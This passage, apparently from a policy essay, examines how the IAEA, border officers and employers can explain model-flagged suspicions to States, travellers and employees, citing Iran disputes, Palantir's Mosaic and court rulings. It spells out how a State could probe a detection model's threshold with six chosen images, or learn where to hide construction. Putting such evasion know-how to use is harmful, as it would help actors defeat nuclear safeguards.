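A State can't answer a question unless it knows what the question is about. If the Agency tells it only that "information indicates undeclared construction", its officials would have to guess which of hundreds of building sites the Agency means. They may also suspect, sometimes with reason, that a rival planted the information. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The Agency could establish this only because it had the documents themselves, rather than a summary, and could compare them with genuine correspondence.

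Andreas Persbo, who then ran the verification organisation Vertic, warned in Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) that software can make false information harder to notice. If analysts feed in a false assumption without marking it as doubtful, he said, "You'll end up convincing yourself that shadows are real." Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a detection nobody can explain could cause a crisis of political legitimacy for safeguards, which seems plausible. The article also claims that States have been reluctant to let the IAEA use "black box" algorithms, but it names no State and cites no document.

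The Agency can reply that the State knows what it built, and can say whether the building is a cold store and produce the plans without a copy of the model. If the Agency disclosed everything, a State with something to hide could learn what the model misses, and governments that supply information might stop doing so. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* argues that a State found in non-compliance should engage openly and correct the problem instead of discrediting the Agency. That is fair once the Board has made a sound finding, but it can't justify withholding the basis of an accusation before then.

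An innocent State mainly needs to know where and when the Agency saw something, what it saw, and how often such flags are wrong. The Agency can often disclose this without revealing what the model fails to flag, which is what a State hiding something would most like to know. The separation isn't perfect, because a list of common false alarms also suggests ways to disguise real activity.

### Disputes so far

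Bloomberg reported in 2018 that software from Palantir, a US data-analysis company founded with CIA funding, was at the core of the IAEA's $50 million Mosaic platform. The software helped the Agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. The Agency had carried out 60 of these in Iran since the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in 2016. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group warned that even a little false information could lead to a flurry of unnecessary inspections. Russia's envoy said the Agency's growing powers were justified only if safeguards remained objective and clear to member states. An IAEA spokesman replied that the data programme ran in "a secure environment" and within its "existing legal framework". That reply does not cover how anyone would catch a false lead.

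By October 2025, people were making the stronger claim that the Agency blindly followed an AI platform's conclusions. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, rejected this claim, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary that warns it may contain errors. The summary reports that he described AI as a way to filter and order information, and said that inspectors draw the conclusions. Bloomberg's reporting doesn't support the claim either, and it is unclear whether the Agency still uses Palantir's software. A State that accepts Grossi's answer might still want to know which leads the software gave inspectors, because those leads can determine where inspectors go.

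Iran's best-documented complaints concern sources and advance notice, not algorithms. In June 2025, Iran International reported that Iran said nobody had told it of key allegations before an IAEA report came out. Iran also attributed the assessment of one site to "fabricated documents" from hostile parties and dismissed satellite images as insufficient evidence that material had moved to another site. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* notes that the report repeated long-standing questions to which Iran had failed to give credible answers. Grossi also told reporters that the report contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier ones, according to UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025). Both accounts could be partly true, since the IAEA could have raised old questions using new documents.

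Inspectors can lose access because of these arguments. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, quoted by Crisis Group, objected to accusations based on "stolen and alleged documents". He said that if the accusations continued, the cameras Iran had accepted under the 2015 deal were no longer needed.

Showing the evidence doesn't always persuade the accused government. Iran, for example, rejected satellite images that it knew about. But the evidence can still help the rest of the Board decide which side to believe.

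### Five ways to disclose

| Option | What it can prove | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Share the observation without the model | That the building exists and roughly when it appeared | The source, date and sharpness of the images |
| Publish test results | How often the model is wrong in similar places | Its blind spots, if the results are detailed |
| Demonstrate the tool on agreed data | That this version performs as claimed | Its limits, if the State picks the data |
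| Independent audit under confidentiality | That the records and tests support the Agency's account | Little to the State, but a great deal to the auditors |
| Repeat the finding by conventional means | Whether the finding is correct | Almost nothing about the model |

**Sharing the observation** is easy for the building by the river, because the images are commercial and the State could buy them too. The Agency can send the coordinates, the dates and both pictures. Sharing a spy satellite's picture would reveal how much detail that satellite can see, so the Agency should buy a commercial image of the same place instead. Process readings are even easier to share because they came from the State's own plant, and its engineers can examine them even if nobody can explain the model's score.

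The trade record is harder to share, because it could expose an informant. The Agency might describe the shielding windows without naming the source, and ask the State what they were for. If the Agency can't describe a piece of evidence even in outline, it should use that evidence only as a lead, because the State has had no chance to show that it is false.

Published test results should focus on false alarms. A State can cite in its defence the case file's figure of 7 false flags on 360 pairs of images, though it also needs to know how many past flags proved irrelevant. If both new buildings the model missed in those tests were under trees, publishing that detail would show a State where to hide new buildings.

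A demonstration has to use the version of the model that raised the flag. The Agency can make this verifiable by depositing a hash of the model and its threshold with a third party when it authorises them. Anyone can later check that the version demonstrated has the same hash, without seeing its contents.

The State shouldn't choose the test pictures freely, because it could use them to work out the smallest building the model flags. Suppose it knows only that this building is between 0 and 64 metres long. It submits a picture of a 32-metre building, then one of 16 or 48 metres depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so six pictures narrow it to 1 metre. To prevent this, the two sides can agree on a large pool of pictures, draw the test set at random and report only the totals.

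The State could watch all this in Vienna without taking the software home. INFCIRC/153 already gives States similar protection by letting them ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the State's premises.

**Auditors** could see the blind spots, the training pictures and the searches that found nothing. The main obstacle is the confidentiality rule, because outside auditors are neither Board members nor Agency staff. They would probably have to join the staff temporarily or use only data that the States concerned had agreed to release. The State and the Agency could choose them using the arbitration formula in INFCIRC/153, in which each side names one person and those two choose a third. The State would still have to accept the auditors' verdict without being able to check its basis.

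**A conventional check** is the most convincing. If inspectors enter the building and find frozen fish, the flag no longer matters, however well the model performed in tests. The State can't dismiss a discovery of hot cells by attacking the software. But such a check often depends on the accused State's cooperation. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February. Without visits, the Agency has to rely more on images and analysis, which a State can most easily dispute.

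For most flags, the Agency should share the observation, say that software flagged it, and ask for a visit. It can reserve demonstrations and audits for the rare case that depends on the model's output. It should not reproduce the finding by conventional means and then omit the software's role. American lawyers call a similar police practice "parallel construction". A State that discovered the omission could reasonably wonder what else the Agency had left out.

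### A traveller stopped by an alarm

A driver whose lorry sets off a radiation alarm may have little right to an explanation at first. In the United States, officers can carry out routine border searches without a warrant or any particular suspicion, so they don't have to justify a second measurement. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* requires reasonable suspicion to hold someone well beyond a routine inspection. People stopped repeatedly can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, but its reply may not reveal why officers stopped them.

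An arrest gives the driver stronger rights. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, police must promptly tell an arrested person why, and a court must be able to review the detention quickly. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. the United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that police must explain the essential legal and factual grounds in simple, non-technical language. The British government argued that it couldn't disclose the sensitive material behind the arrests. The judges accepted that it could protect its sources, but they ruled against it on this point because it still had to provide some facts showing that the suspicion was reasonable and had not done so.

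An officer could meet that standard by telling a driver, "Your lorry set off a radiation detector. A second measurement indicated caesium-137, and your papers list only ceramics," rather than "The system flagged you." The driver can answer the fuller explanation, perhaps by producing a licence for an industrial gauge. The officer has not disclosed the alarm threshold, which could help a smuggler decide how much shielding to use.

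If a model rates drivers using their travel history, data-protection law may also apply. When EU police or customs officers investigate crime, they generally can't rely on automation alone to make a decision that seriously harms someone, unless a law allows it and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. They can refuse a driver access to the data to protect an investigation, but the driver can then ask the national data-protection authority to check whether the processing was lawful.

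### An employee flagged as an insider risk

An insider is someone who could use authorised access to steal material or sabotage a site. Suppose a model checks the door and computer records of 2,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft. If it detects 90% of people planning thefts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 20 innocent employees and probably the one planning the theft. An employer that suspends everyone flagged will mostly punish innocent people.

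The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. An employer that routinely acts on a supplier's risk score may therefore fall under the rule even if a manager formally makes the decision.

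In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that the person can demand a clear account of how the system used their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, may be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National security exemptions can limit these rights and may cover some vetting at nuclear sites.

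Under section 73.56 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, as it stood in 2025, an employee who loses unescorted access at a US nuclear plant must be able to learn the grounds, supply more information and request an impartial internal review. The rule does not require the plant to explain any software used in the decision. The Commission has been revising its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025, so readers should check the current text.

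Employees with security clearances can have much less protection. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), a British immigration officer challenged his suspension and the loss of his clearance as discriminatory. The UK Supreme Court allowed the tribunal to consider secret evidence in his absence, while a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represented his interests. It also held that he had no automatic right to even the gist of that evidence. Special advocates can find errors, but once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't ask the employee about it, so they may never hear an innocent explanation.

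Where secrecy allows, the employer should tell the employee what was observed and ask for an explanation before acting on it. For example, a manager could say, "Your badge opened the store on four nights in May when you had no shift. Why were you there?" The employee might answer that he was covering for a sick colleague, which the manager can check against the rota. If the manager told him only that his risk score was 0.87, he would not know what to explain.
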